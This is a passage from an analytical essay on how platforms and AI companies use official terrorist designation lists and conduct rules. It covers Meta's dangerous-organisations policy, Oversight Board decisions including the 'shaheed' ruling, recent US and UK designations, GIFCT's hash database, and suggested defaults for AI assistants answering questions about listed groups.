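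Some entries on Meta's list are very hard to defend. The Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company and the Palestinian Relief and Development Fund, an aid charity based in Britain, were in the same tier as the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab. Both names came from the US Treasury's list, which exists to cut off money. Clio and the Contemporary's *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (2026) traces the Treasury list to an order that President George W. Bush signed after the attacks of September 2001. The order also covers those who support terrorists. The Treasury sanctioned the tractor maker in 2018 as part of a business network that it said financed the Basij, an Iranian paramilitary force. It listed the charity in 2003 as a funder of Hamas, but Britain's charity regulator investigated and let it keep operating. Freezing the tractor company's assets may well make sense as sanctions policy,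 but that doesn't mean praise for the company endangers anyone. Just Security's *So, What Does Facebook Take Down?* argues that American law did not oblige Meta to remove such praise.

Meta also made mistakes that did not come from the Treasury. It listed Crimethinc and It's Going Down, two anarchist publishers, as "armed militias", and did not explain why when The Intercept asked. Other entries are less odd than they sound. The list named more than 200 musical acts, and white supremacists use music to recruit. It also named Joseph Goebbels, who is long dead, but his admirers are often the people a hate policy is meant to catch.

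### The dispute over the list's composition

The Intercept showed the material to several critics. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, saw two systems, with the heaviest penalties falling on Muslim regions and communities. Ángel Díaz, who taught law at UCLA, thought Meta had created the militia category to respond to politically powerful groups without restricting much discussion of them. Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that by following American designations, a global platform reproduces American power over people who already have little.

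Meta denied favouring the American right. It said its definition of terrorism was "agnostic to religion, region, political outlook, or ideology" and that it assigned tiers by behaviour. It had put more than 250 white supremacist groups in Tier 1, its top tier, while the UN, the EU and five national governments had together designated 13. Tier 1 also included American groups that met its definitions, such as the neo-Nazi Atomwaffen Division, listed as terrorists, and the Proud Boys, listed as a hate group. Meta said it had created the militia category in 2020 to restrict more groups.

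The proportions alone cannot settle this argument. Suppose that 800 groups in one region and 40 in another meet a definition of terrorism, and that a company lists three-quarters of each. Its list will have 600 groups from the first region and 30 from the second, even though it treated both regions the same way. A company would reach the same totals by listing all 600 eligible groups in the first region and only a quarter of 120 in the second. Telling these cases apart requires a count of eligible groups, which neither Meta nor its critics produced. The terrorism category also mixed organisations with individuals, charities and businesses, so its size partly reflects how thoroughly the Treasury investigates a group's finances.

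The way names reached the list is better evidence for the critics. A neutral definition offers no protection if nobody applies it, and it's hard to see how anyone could have applied Meta's to a tractor factory. York's complaint is supported even without a count, because Bush's order is directed at foreign people and organisations. A company that copies the resulting list will therefore lean towards foreign names before its own staff have made any decisions.

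Patel also noticed that groups the SPLC classes as anti-Muslim were "overwhelmingly absent". This is closer to a real test because it starts from a list that Meta did not compile. The SPLC does not require a group to be violent, and neither did Meta's hate category, which covered groups that repeatedly dehumanised people or called for harm to them. It would be useful to know how many of the missing groups met that description.

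The evidence on the militias is more mixed. American intelligence officials had concluded that year that militias were among the most lethal domestic extremist threats, but that does not show which of the 900 groups had been violent. Brian Fishman, who ran the policy when the list leaked, later described one relevant decision in Brookings' *Dual use regulation*. Meta's criteria called for clear examples of violence by a distinct organisation. The boogaloo movement, whose followers talk of a second American civil war, had violent members but hardly any organisation, and Meta needed an intense investigation before it designated one network within the movement in 2020. Criteria like these can be neutral about ideology and still affect movements unequally, because they make it harder to designate those that avoid formal structure. The Klansman Louis Beam recommended such "leaderless resistance"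 decades ago to protect white supremacists from government crackdowns.

Meta's comparison with governments is accurate, but governments are a weak standard given how few far-right groups Meserole and Byman found on official lists. The critics also disagreed on a remedy. York complained that Meta was going "well beyond" American policy, while Patel's point about anti-Muslim groups implies that it should have gone further. Some people in the affected countries also wanted more names. In BenarNews' *Leaked Facebook Blacklist Targets Militants in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Philippines* (2021), a retired Bangladeshi general welcomed the listing of local militants and called it "a tip of the iceberg".

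### The case for keeping a list

After the leak, Fishman admitted that the policy was "blunt", BenarNews reported. But a company without a list has to decide about each group as it comes up. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, dropped the neo-Nazi Daily Stormer in 2017 after its chief executive, Matthew Prince, "woke up one morning and decided" to do so. Meserole and Byman call this arbitrary and would prefer that companies borrow a list, even an imperfect one. Prince also disliked having this power. After Cloudflare dropped the forum 8chan, he said the hard part was defining a policy the company could enforce "transparently and consistently", according to Brookings' *How to create a terrorism designation process useful to technology companies*.

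Lists also save time. Once moderators know that an account belongs to Islamic State, they can close it without judging each post. Fishman describes an early system at Facebook in which staff collected and assessed the group's propaganda, and software then found copies of it. Small companies have the most to gain. Instagram had 13 employees and 30 million users when Facebook bought it, and a company with so few staff is not going to employ an expert on Philippine insurgencies. Tech Against Terrorism's *The designation of the Russian Imperial Movement by the US State Department* (2020) reports that lists help the smaller platforms the organization works with make good decisions.

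Official lists can also give companies firmer grounds to act. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies fund, weighs their benefits and dangers in *Risk Mitigation in Applying Government Terrorist Designation Lists*. Canada's listing of the Proud Boys in 2021 led the group's Canadian chapters to dissolve, and GIFCT thinks the listing let companies act more fully against a group they might otherwise have considered "awful but lawful". The same guidance warns that governments have used designations against civilians, opponents and the media.

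The last argument for lists is that they are harder to evade than conduct rules. A careful recruiter may post football scores and charity appeals for months without breaking any conduct rule. Fishman expects extremists to reword whatever a content rule forbids, but rewording posts does not get a banned organisation back onto a platform. A banned group can still change its name, as Boogaloo supporters did when they began to write "Big Luau" and "Fiesta Boys". Specialists understood these names at once, but Meta found it harder to keep ordinary moderators up to date without also catching innocent posts.

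These arguments are weaker for an AI assistant. Fishman says platforms remove even banal praise because they cannot separate it from dangerous material at scale, but an assistant has more context to judge by. A list is also easier to evade. On a platform, a group needs a recognisable name so that followers can find it, but someone who asks an assistant for a recruitment leaflet can leave the name out and add it afterwards. A list still helps when the user gives the name.

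### Cartels and antifa groups

Since 2025 the American government has made its own list a more controversial source. In February 2025 the State Department designated eight criminal organisations as terrorists, including the Sinaloa cartel and the gang MS-13 (Rubio, 2025, *Terrorist Designations Of International Cartels*). The United States had never designated criminal groups as terrorists before. By the end of December the administration had added 25 groups of all kinds in less than a year, more than any previous administration had added in four years (The Washington Times, 2025). The cartels stay on the list unless the Secretary of State, Congress or a court removes them.

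President Trump argues that cartels should be called terrorists because fentanyl kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, far more than jihadists do. Those deaths are a good reason for an AI company to refuse to help a cartel, but not obviously a reason to call it a terrorist group. Meserole and Byman advise companies to keep cartels separate from terrorist groups, because terrorists use violence for a political cause and cartels use it for profit. The label would make little difference to a company with a separate category for crime. Meta had cartels in its top tier in 2021, four years before the State Department listed them as terrorists. A company that copied the American terrorist list and had no such category would start restricting the Sinaloa cartel as soon as it was listed, and could then refuse to help with a narcocorrido, a traditional kind of ballad about traffickers.

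The new designations also make the American list a less useful guide to what other countries think. Phillips (2025) explains in *The end of US-led global counter-terrorism?* that allies and other countries have often followed the American list when updating their own, but that the lists are now starting to diverge strongly.

The dispute over antifa is about whether the threat exists in the form the government describes. In September 2025, after the killing of the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed an order that called antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, a domestic terrorist organisation. American law has no procedure for designating domestic groups the way the State Department designates foreign ones. In November the department instead designated four groups in Germany, Italy and Greece. *Italian 'extremist group' sanctioned for helping leftists evade police* (Crozier, 2026)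 reports that in August 2026 the administration imposed sanctions on an Italian technology collective, saying its digital tools help extremists commit crimes.

Jason Blazakis, a terrorism scholar who used to run the State Department office that prepares designations, argues in *Trump's antifa terrorism threat does not exist* (2026) that the administration has invented an organisation. Patel (2026), in *Trump Administration Linking Its Domestic Enemies to Foreign Terrorists*, warns that false claims of foreign ties could let the government use tools meant for Islamic State against its opponents at home. However, a German court has convicted people linked to Antifa Ost, one of the four European groups, over a series of assaults on neo-Nazis. A government can be right that such a group is violent even if it is wrong about the wider antifa movement.

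That distinction matters a great deal for an assistant because many people use "antifa" to describe a political attitude, and a company that filtered for the word would restrict all of them because of four small groups. The Italian collective, Autistici/Inventati, raises a different problem because it provides websites and communications to other people. Monroy (2026), a critic of the campaign, writes in *Anti-Antifa through the state back door* that thousands of groups lost these services after the sanctions. If an AI company treated any link to the collective as a sign of terrorism, it would cast suspicion on all of those groups. In November 2026, Monroy described the campaign as still under way and the collective as its latest target.

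### Palestine Action

The dispute in Britain is about how much of a group's activity must be terrorism before the government can ban it. Palestine Action is a protest group that breaks into and damages sites it links to Israel's military. Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, banned it under the Terrorism Act in the summer of 2025. Its co-founder Huda Ammori challenged the ban, and the High Court found it unlawful in February 2026. In June the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling and called the ban a "justified and proportionate" interference with free expression. As a result, more than 700 cases against the group's supporters were set to go ahead (Jewish Chronicle, *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead*, 2026).

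The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November and reserved judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). The ban stays in force unless the justices overturn it. Police have arrested more than 3,000 people since the ban began, including 27 outside the court on the first day of the hearing.

Ammori's lawyers told the court that only 3 of Palestine Action's 385 actions over five years, less than 1 percent, had met the legal definition of terrorism. A percentage is a poor test because most of what any organisation does is routine, and a group that carried out three massacres among hundreds of peaceful marches would still belong on a list. The gravity of the three actions matters more. The Home Office argued that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody uses violence or intends to endanger life.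 Two Jewish organisations added that activists had attacked Jewish charities and businesses, while a group of pro-Palestinian Jewish organisations called the claim that Palestine Action targeted Jews a "fundamental fallacy".

If the justices uphold the ban, they will have settled whether Cooper acted lawfully, but not whether a company outside Britain should view Palestine Action as it views Islamic State. Green, in *What the Palestine Action appeal decision tells us about terrorism law*, observes that the appeal ruling leaves ministers with broad powers under an already broad law. An AI company that copies the British list applies those ministers' discretionary decisions to its users everywhere.

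A company could limit the damage by treating official lists as nominations. It would check accounts against the full lists, as the law requires, but would apply its own published definition to each name before restricting what its assistant says. Islamic State would easily meet the definition, and the tractor company would not. Cartels would go into a category for crime, and each antifa group would be listed only if there were evidence of violence by that group.

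Palestine Action would still be difficult to classify, because its status would depend on whether the definition includes damage to property. Facebook's 2018 definition covered violence "against persons or property", but the version that The Intercept found in 2021 referred only to violence against civilians. A company that did not want to take a side could leave the group off its voluntary list, follow British law on inviting support for it, and rely on a conduct rule against helping anyone break into an airbase.

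## Deciding what may be said about a listed name

Once a company has chosen the names on its list, it has to decide what people may say about them. Banning every mention would stop newspapers from posting reports of an Islamic State attack, but if the company bans no speech, it can use the list only to close accounts. Meta has rewritten its rule on speech about listed names several times, often after the Oversight Board found that it had removed something harmless.

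### Meta's categories and exceptions

Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy currently bars users from glorifying, supporting or representing a Tier 1 entity. A user *glorifies* a listed group by arguing that its violence or hatred was justified, celebrating that violence or hatred as an achievement, or saying they want to join. One of Meta's examples is "Hitler did nothing wrong." *Support* includes giving money or goods and recruiting, which Meta calls material support, as well as channelling and calls to action, such as posting a group's telephone number. Quoting a listed group directly counts as channelling unless a caption condemns the group, discusses it neutrally or reports news. *Representation* means claiming to belong to a group or running a page in its name.

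Meta may also remove *unclear references* to Tier 1 entities and to attacks it has designated. Examples are a joke with no obvious target, an uncaptioned photograph of a listed leader, and a positive remark unrelated to violence. For Tier 2 groups, Meta forbids glorification, material support and representation, but not channelling or unclear references.

The exceptions cover reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. A user may write, for instance, that al-Qaeda is less of a threat than Islamic State because it lacks leadership and money. Meta expects users to make their purpose clear, and by default it removes a post whose purpose is ambiguous. It told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, because this reduces subjectivity and bias and keeps the policy workable at scale. This is a serious argument, because reviewers who guess at strangers' motives will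 bring their own prejudices to the job. But the default puts the burden of every ambiguity on users, who cannot check whether the person they are writing about is on the list.

Until December 2023, Meta's main rule banned "praise", which included speaking positively about a listed group in any respect. The Intercept (2023) reported in August that Meta had told its staff it would ban "glorification" instead and allow more "social and political discourse". A user who writes that the Taliban repaired a road no longer breaks the main rule, because the remark does not celebrate violence, but Meta can still remove it as an unclear reference if it finds the user's purpose uncertain. Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* page for advertisements is stricter and still bans praise of listed names in every tier.

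### Six decisions on posts

In October 2020 a Facebook user posted a quotation, wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, saying that arguments should appeal to emotion and that truth does not matter. Facebook's "memory" feature had suggested reposting it. The user meant it as a comment on Donald Trump's presidency, and friends who replied seem to have understood this. Facebook removed the post because it treated any quotation from a listed person as support unless the user explained otherwise, and its reviewers did not look at the replies. In *Nazi quote* (2021), the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to restore the post because the quotation did not promote Nazi ideology and the public rules did not make clear that users had to explain themselves. The Board accepted that a platform may sometimes have to remove posts when there is too little context, but in this case the replies and the election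 campaign provided enough context.

Facebook published definitions of praise, support and representation in June 2021, as the Oversight Board had recommended, but the definitions did not prevent the same mistake. Meta's *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023) concerns four more posts that Meta had wrongly removed, all quoting a line attributed to Goebbels about how people come to believe repeated lies. The Board noted that each user had shared the line as criticism.

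The second case concerned Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the PKK, whom Turkey has held on a prison island since 1999. In January 2021 an Instagram user in the United States posted Öcalan's picture and invited people to discuss ending his solitary confinement. Two moderators in turn judged the post a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. After the Board took the case, Facebook found internal guidance from 2017, written partly with Öcalan in mind, that allowed users to discuss how listed people are treated in custody. Facebook had failed to transfer the guidance to a new review system in 2018, so most moderators had worked without it for three years. Facebook said it could not tell how many posts it had removed as a result.

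In *Öcalan's isolation*, the Oversight Board held that the post should have stayed up even without the lost guidance, because the user had endorsed neither the PKK nor violence. The Board also blamed secrecy for the delay in finding the error. Users who don't know that an exception exists can't point out that a company has stopped applying it. Meta's published policy now allows people to discuss the human rights of listed individuals.

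In May 2021 Hamas's armed wing gave Israel until 6 p.m. to withdraw its forces from the al-Aqsa Mosque and a nearby district of Jerusalem. Al Jazeera reported the threat on Facebook, and a user in Egypt shared the report with the caption "Ooh". Facebook removed the shared copy but left Al Jazeera's original post up. The reviewer who handled the user's appeal did not speak Arabic and relied on an automated translation. Facebook barred the user from posting for three days and from livestreaming or advertising for 30 days.

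In *Shared Al Jazeera post*, the Oversight Board affirmed that people generally have as much right to repost news as media companies have to publish it. Facebook had restored the post once the Board took the case. The threat it reported was already in media around the world, so removing one copy in Egypt did little to reduce its effect. Some Board members worried that Al Jazeera had given so little context that it could have acted as a conduit for Hamas. The Board asked for criteria and examples to explain the exceptions. Meta published examples in August 2023, removed them that December and restored them in February 2024.

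In January 2022 a widely read Urdu-language newspaper in India reported on Facebook that the Taliban had promised to reopen schools and colleges for girls and women in March. Two Urdu-speaking reviewers in turn decided that the post was praise, and Meta removed it and penalised both the newspaper's page and the person who ran it. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), but understood why the reviewers had seen the post as praise. Under Meta's internal guidance, they had to remove anything that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group, which a promise to educate girls might well do. The guidance did not define news reporting. The Board asked Meta to narrow its guidance on praise and to make clear that a news report may include positive statements. Meta clarified its definition of praise and, in August 2023, defined news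 reporting.

Meta had already found its rule hard to apply in Afghanistan. After the Taliban took power in August 2021, Meta made a series of temporary exceptions, according to internal documents that journalists obtained and the Board describes. For 12 days, "government figures" could acknowledge the Taliban as the country's official government without risking penalties. Meta also let people share the interior ministry's posts on matters such as traffic regulations. A governing group issues many statements of this kind, and a rule designed for propaganda is poorly suited to them.

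The next decision upheld Meta's removal of two posts about Greece's June 2023 election campaign. The first showed a leaflet for a candidate of the Spartans, a legal party, with a statement that Ilias Kasidiaris supported the party. Kasidiaris, a former spokesman for the neo-Nazi Golden Dawn, was serving a prison sentence for helping to lead a criminal organisation, and Meta had listed him as a hate figure. According to Meta's *Greek 2023 Elections Campaign Bundle*, the second post showed the logo of another party, National Party–Greeks, with the word "Spartans". Meta had listed National Party–Greeks too.

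The Oversight Board's *Greek 2023 Elections Campaign* (2024) upheld both removals. A majority of the Board considered them consistent with Meta's human rights responsibilities, but the Board asked Meta to clarify its exception for social and political discourse. The leaflet is the harder case, because Greek voters had good reason to want to know whom Kasidiaris supported. A newspaper could have reported his endorsement under Meta's exception for news, but the candidate was using it to win votes.

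The last of the six cases concerned a video from the war in Sudan that a Facebook user shared in August 2023. In it, a man who said he belonged to the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group fighting the Sudanese army, displayed a prisoner and promised to capture anyone who worked against the RSF. Three users reported the video, but Meta's software gave it a low priority and closed the reports without anyone looking at them. Meta removed the video as channelling only after the Board asked about it two months later.

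In *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive*, the Oversight Board agreed that the video should come down. The caption neither condemned the RSF nor reported news, and spreading the group's threats during a war could lead to real violence. The video also broke a separate conduct rule against exposing prisoners of war, which would have applied whoever had filmed the prisoner. But only specialist teams could enforce that rule, and ordinary moderators had no instructions to send them such posts, so the list-based rule was the only one ordinary moderators could have used.

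Even so, the Board was uneasy about how the listing affected people in Sudan. Meta had designated the RSF that August without announcing it, and the United States had not listed the group, so the public had no way to know. The RSF controlled parts of the country, and civilians there relied on Facebook, including the RSF's own channels, for news of fighting and safe routes. Experts told the Board that the designation had reduced this information and pushed the RSF towards personal accounts that were harder to monitor. A minority of members thought the RSF's abuses were so well known that users could have expected the restriction. The Board asked Meta to check whether it had trained its video software on enough examples from different wars and languages. The problem of listed groups that also govern arose again in 2024, when one took power in Syria.

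### How "shaheed" became a trigger

In these cases, moderators had to decide what a post meant. Meta did not require that judgement for one Arabic word, *shaheed*. It is an honorific for someone who has died, and speakers of many other languages have borrowed it. The usual English translation is "martyr". People use *shaheed* for militants, but also for soldiers and for the victims of accidents, natural disasters and terrorist attacks. The New Zealand government used the plural for the people killed in the Christchurch mosque shootings. The word is also a first name and a surname.

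Meta presumed that anyone who called a listed person "shaheed" was praising them. It removed the post whatever else it contained, allowed none of the usual exceptions, and gave the user a severe strike. To apply the rule, a moderator needed to recognise only a listed person and one word. Meta said that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

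Meta knew that it was removing innocent posts under the rule. It began a review in 2020 and consulted outside experts, but could not agree on a replacement. In February 2023 it asked the Oversight Board for advice. The Board's opinion, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, describes posts that Meta would remove under the rule. A government might announce the death of a listed person and use the customary honorific. A human rights worker might condemn the summary execution of a listed militant. A resident might complain about the condition of a road whose official name includes "shaheed" and the name of a listed man.

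The Board found the ban overbroad under the three-part test. Preventing terrorism was a legitimate aim, but Meta was removing many posts that did nothing to undermine that aim. The ban fell most heavily on Arabic speakers and on Muslims who speak other languages that use the word. It also discouraged journalism in the places where listed groups are most active, because a news outlet could lose its page for following local convention. Meta could pursue the same aim with a narrower rule, since it already forbade glorification, support and incitement.

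However, the Board found no research showing that the word causes violence, although it acknowledged individual cases in which a desire for martyrdom was linked to violent acts. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, it delayed publication and commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties. This is good evidence that the word is usually used innocently, but weaker evidence about the ban, because few of the posts mentioned a listed person or group and the researchers could not see posts Meta had already removed.

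Meta had offered the Board three options. The first was to keep the ban. The second was to allow the word where a post clearly fitted an exception and contained neither additional praise nor a "signal of violence". The third was to skip the question of exceptions and remove the word only when it came with additional praise, support, representation or a signal of violence. The last two differ mostly in procedure. Under the second, a moderator would first have to establish that the post was, for example, journalism or scholarship, which Meta expected to be slow and error-prone. Under the third, the moderator would start by looking for the content that justified removal.

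The Board chose a version of the third option and cut Meta's six signals to three. It kept images of weapons and statements about using or carrying them. Meta had also proposed any reference to real-world violence, which the Board narrowed to attacks that Meta has formally designated. It rejected military language and references to looting or property damage as too broad, and it dropped calls for violence against people because another policy already covers them. A moderator who applies the Board's test to a post that calls a listed person "shaheed" has to ask:

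1. Does the post break another rule, for example by glorifying the person's violence, or is it unclear for some reason besides the word?
2. Does it show a weapon, advocate carrying or using one, or refer to a designated attack?
3. If the answer to either question is yes, is the user nonetheless reporting, discussing the person neutrally or condemning them?

Meta's own third option lacked the last step. The Board added it because news reports of a militant's death often include a photograph of him with a gun.

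A minority of the Board dissented. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist groups do use the word to honour killers, which can attract recruits. Others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the mistaken removals to justify loosening the rule, and some preferred the second option. *Shaheed*, by CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism online, also opposes the change. CyberWell had examined 300 posts and submitted its findings to the Board. The members who wanted more data were right to ask for it, because nobody had published an estimate of how many of the removed posts were dangerous. But the lack of data also undermines the case for the ban, and under the three-part test the company must justify a restriction.

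In May 2024 Meta responded to the central recommendation by saying only that it was assessing whether the new test was feasible. SMEX, a digital rights group, criticised this response as vague. Meta then tried the Board's version on a sample of posts from the countries where people use the word most. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* records that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech disproportionately, and in July Meta agreed to adopt the test in full.

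The only published measurement of the effect comes from the Board's data team. Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* reports that, after the change, the number of daily posts containing the word with more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5 percent across Facebook and Instagram. This suggests that the old rule had suppressed a good deal of speech, partly because people avoided the word for fear of a penalty. However, events in the Middle East may account for part of the rise, and the figure does not show how many of the additional posts mentioned listed people or how many were harmful. The Board had asked Meta to put the three signals in its public rules, but Meta's policy does not mention "shaheed", so users still have to learn of the change from Meta's reports to the Board.

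### What the exceptions do to the list

Each correction in these cases requires moderators to judge what the user is doing. Moderators used to remove posts just for quoting Goebbels, but now they consider whether the user is quoting him to criticise a politician. Users may name Öcalan if they are discussing his treatment in prison. Meta started with something close to an entity list for speech and has moved towards a hybrid rule, in which a listed name prompts a moderator to review the post and the decision depends largely on what the user is doing.

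The list still affects the outcome when the act is unclear. If a user posts a photograph of an unlisted warlord without a caption, Meta has no reason under this policy to remove it. If the warlord is in Tier 1, Meta can remove the same photograph. Listing a name therefore lets Meta resolve doubt against the user. That may be defensible for Islamic State, whose supporters have good reason to post ambiguously. It is much harder to defend for the tractor manufacturer that Meta copied from the US Treasury's list.

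A hybrid rule is also harder to apply. In the Öcalan, Al Jazeera and Taliban cases, a second reviewer repeated the first one's mistake, and in the last two Meta could not explain why, because its moderators do not record their reasons. The Oversight Board chooses unusual cases, so these errors are weak evidence of how often Meta gets such posts wrong. Error rates by language would be better evidence, but Meta has declined to publish them, though the Board has asked more than once. The cases do show that an exception in the public rules is of little use to moderators who have no definition of it.

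Meta has used the same combination of a name and a signal elsewhere. Barrientos, in *Meta’s New “Antifa” Policy Is Triggering a Censorship Backlash*, reports that Meta now targets posts that mention "antifa" together with signals of a threat, and warns that the signals are broad enough to catch posts about antifascists in the Second World War. The "shaheed" test suggests addressing this by using a few narrow signals and keeping the exceptions available even when a signal is present.

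### The same judgements for an assistant

An AI company that lists a group faces the same questions about its assistant's answers. Meta's categories are a reasonable starting point, but an assistant can often resolve the doubts that lead Meta to remove a post. The defaults below reflect this difference.

| Task involving a listed group | Closest part of Meta's policy | Reasonable default for an assistant |
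|---|---|---|
| Explain its history, aims or finances | Neutral discussion | Answer fully, including facts that reflect well on the group |
| Summarise its manifesto or a speech | Reporting or neutral discussion | Answer, attribute the claims to the group, and omit instructions for attacks and ways to join or donate |
| Quote one of its leaders | Channelling, unless the user adds context | Quote what the purpose requires, check the attribution, and say who was speaking and when |
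| Translate its statement | Channelling, if the user posts the translation without context | Translate for someone who wants to understand it; refuse to prepare an edition for the group to distribute |
| Argue its case in a debate | Glorification, if the speech defends its violence | Argue for its political aims, and report its defence of violence as the group's own view |
| Write fiction about its members | No exception for fiction, only for satire | Write believable characters, but no long speech that would work as propaganda outside the story |
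| Draft its recruitment post | Material support | Refuse, whether or not the group is listed |

An assistant's advantage is clearest with quotations, because it can write the caption itself. Meta removed a quotation attributed to Goebbels because the user had not written one. More usefully, an assistant can tell the user that Goebbels was not the source. The caption should state facts, such as the speaker, the date and what happened afterwards, and need not condemn Nazism after every quotation a historian requests.

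Assistants should be freer to translate a group's statements than Meta's rule on channelling would suggest. A family in Sudan may need to read an RSF notice about which roads are closed, and a reporter may need to know exactly what a spokesman threatened. Neither spreads the group's message by understanding it. But a user who wants the same notice in five languages, formatted for the RSF's channels, is helping the group spread its message. In the United States, if the group were a designated terrorist organisation, that request could also raise the material-support question the Supreme Court considered in *Holder*.

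The honorific "shaheed" is hard to translate. If an assistant always translates it as "martyr", some ordinary death notices will sound like tributes to militants, and a filter applied to the English version may block them. The assistant can instead keep the Arabic word and explain it, or choose an English phrase that fits the person who died. The word is not a reason to refuse when a user asks for help with a memorial to a brother killed in an airstrike.

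The classroom debate is harder, because a literal reading of Meta's rule would forbid part of an ordinary exercise. Meta treats a claim as glorification if it makes a listed group's violence seem "acceptable or reasonable", but it permits "peaceful advocacy for particular political outcomes". A student who has to speak for the PKK can make a strong case for Kurdish self-government without defending a bombing. If the motion is about armed struggle itself, the student also needs the group's reasons for fighting. An assistant can give those reasons in full, attributed to the PKK, along with the attacks on civilians that an opponent will bring up. The resulting speech may be less rousing than the student wants. A company could reasonably go further for a debate and let the assistant write the speech in the first person, since the audience already knows from the format that the speaker may not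 believe it.

Fiction has no comparable safeguard once someone copies a passage out of the story. A novelist may need a recruiter persuasive enough that readers understand why a teenager follows him. The assistant can show this through their conversation, the teenager's loneliness and the recruiter's promises. If the user then asks for the recruiter's speech on its own, at full length and with a real group's name and contact details, the assistant should refuse, as it would for any other recruitment post.

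## Writing a rule about conduct

A company that refuses to write recruitment posts for any violent group, listed or not, is already applying a conduct rule. The main argument for such a rule is that some of the most dangerous people belong to no group that could be listed. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Attack on Christchurch Mosques found that he planned the attack alone, belonged to no group and had no recruiter. Far-right material online probably influenced his thinking, and a memory card in his drone held the manifesto of the man who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011. *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call* calls him a "lone actor" rather than a "lone wolf" because he was in contact with other far-right extremists, but on both accounts there was no organisation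 to designate.

New militias and online networks cause the same problem at first, because an entity rule has no effect on them until somebody notices them, gathers evidence and completes a listing.

Christchurch is weaker evidence that a conduct rule would have stopped the gunman, because he kept his plans in private notes and his manifesto became public only on the day of the attack. According to the Royal Commission's *Consolidated findings* (2020), the only information that could have alerted public agencies was an email he sent to the Parliamentary Service just before the attack. An assistant might see more than the agencies did, because people ask it things they would never post. The gunman looked up prayer times, saved a video of the inside of one mosque and used YouTube tutorials to modify his guns. Many people ask about each of these things for innocent reasons, so an assistant could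 have recognised the danger only if he had asked about several of them together or said why he was asking.

### How the industry went beyond the UN list

The case for conduct rules is stronger for the aftermath of the attack, when copies of the gunman's video and manifesto spread across the internet. Two months later, Microsoft, Twitter, Facebook, Google and Amazon promised in their *Joint Statement in Support of Christchurch Call* to expressly prohibit the distribution of "terrorist and violent extremist content", but they did not define the phrase.

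GIFCT, the industry forum, had to be more exact because its member companies share a database. When a company removes a terrorist image or video, it can add the file's hash to the database so other members can find copies and decide whether to remove them. At first the database accepted only material from entities on the UN list, the one standard the founding companies could agree on. GIFCT labelled each item as a credible threat, graphic violence against defenceless people, glorification, or recruitment and instruction. The database therefore followed a hybrid rule that required both a listed producer and a described kind of content.

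By July 2021, GIFCT's hash-sharing database held hashes of about 320,000 distinct images and videos, according to GIFCT (2021), and 93 percent were of material linked to the UN list. Glorification made up 77 percent, while threats, recruitment and instruction, which an assistant most needs to refuse, together made up less than 2 percent.

The rest came from attacks by people outside the UN list. After the Christchurch attack, GIFCT created a protocol for sharing hashes of an attacker's own footage. It applies when recorded or livestreamed footage of a real attack shows murder or attempted murder and is spreading on members' platforms or seems certain to. None of these conditions requires a link to a group. GIFCT used the protocol after shootings in Halle, Germany, in 2019 and Glendale, Arizona, in 2020.

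The Christchurch manifesto still did not qualify, although the man who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, later in 2019 cited it as an inspiration. One reason was that its author was not on the UN list. The other was that the database could not handle PDF files, so adding his name would not have been enough. In 2021 GIFCT announced three new categories:

- manifestos by violent extremist and terrorist attackers;
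- publications that carry a terrorist group's branding;
- links to terrorist material that Tech Against Terrorism has reported to the companies hosting it.

Only the first of these clearly avoids relying on a list of groups. Tech Against Terrorism reports links from Islamic State, al-Qaeda and far-right groups that the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand has designated. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters that GIFCT would use those countries' lists to add material from groups such as the Proud Boys. Much of the expansion beyond the UN list therefore consisted of adding other lists. It still served one of GIFCT's aims, correcting the database's heavy concentration on Islamist groups.

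GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out a way for material to qualify without a UN listing or a recent attack. The material has to pass four tests, which GIFCT calls behavioural:

1. The producer is not a government body.
2. The content carries an identifier, such as a logo, slogan or code, that links it to a violent extremist group or ideology.
3. Hatred of people with a protected characteristic, such as race or religion, is central to the group or movement.
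4. The content calls for violence by civilians or vigilantes to advance that ideology.

Only the last test is about what the content urges people to do. An anonymous network with no recognisable symbols fails the second test, and a militia that wants to kill tax officials because it hates the government fails the third. The tests are understandably narrow, because one company's mistaken hash can affect users on many services. But an AI company that copied them for its own assistant would miss many of the people a conduct rule should cover.

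*A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent Extremist & Terrorist Content* (Davey, Comerford and colleagues, 2021) offers a better starting point for an assistant. It sorts material by whether it is inspirational, ideological or instructional, whether it is violent, and whether it comes from a group. Under this scheme, a group's involvement helps to describe the material but is not a condition for acting on it. For example, a bomb manual is instructional and violent whether or not it carries a group's logo.

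### The parts of a conduct rule

A conduct rule has to specify which acts it covers, what the user must intend or know, how likely the harm must be, and what is exempt. European law provides a worked model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) requires hosting services to remove terrorist content within an hour of receiving an official order. It concerns material that users make available to the public, so it probably does not cover an assistant's private answers, but a company could adapt its definition. Terrorist content is material that does at least one of the following:

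- incites terrorist offences, for example by glorifying terrorist acts, and so causes a danger that someone will commit one;
- solicits people to commit or contribute to such an offence;
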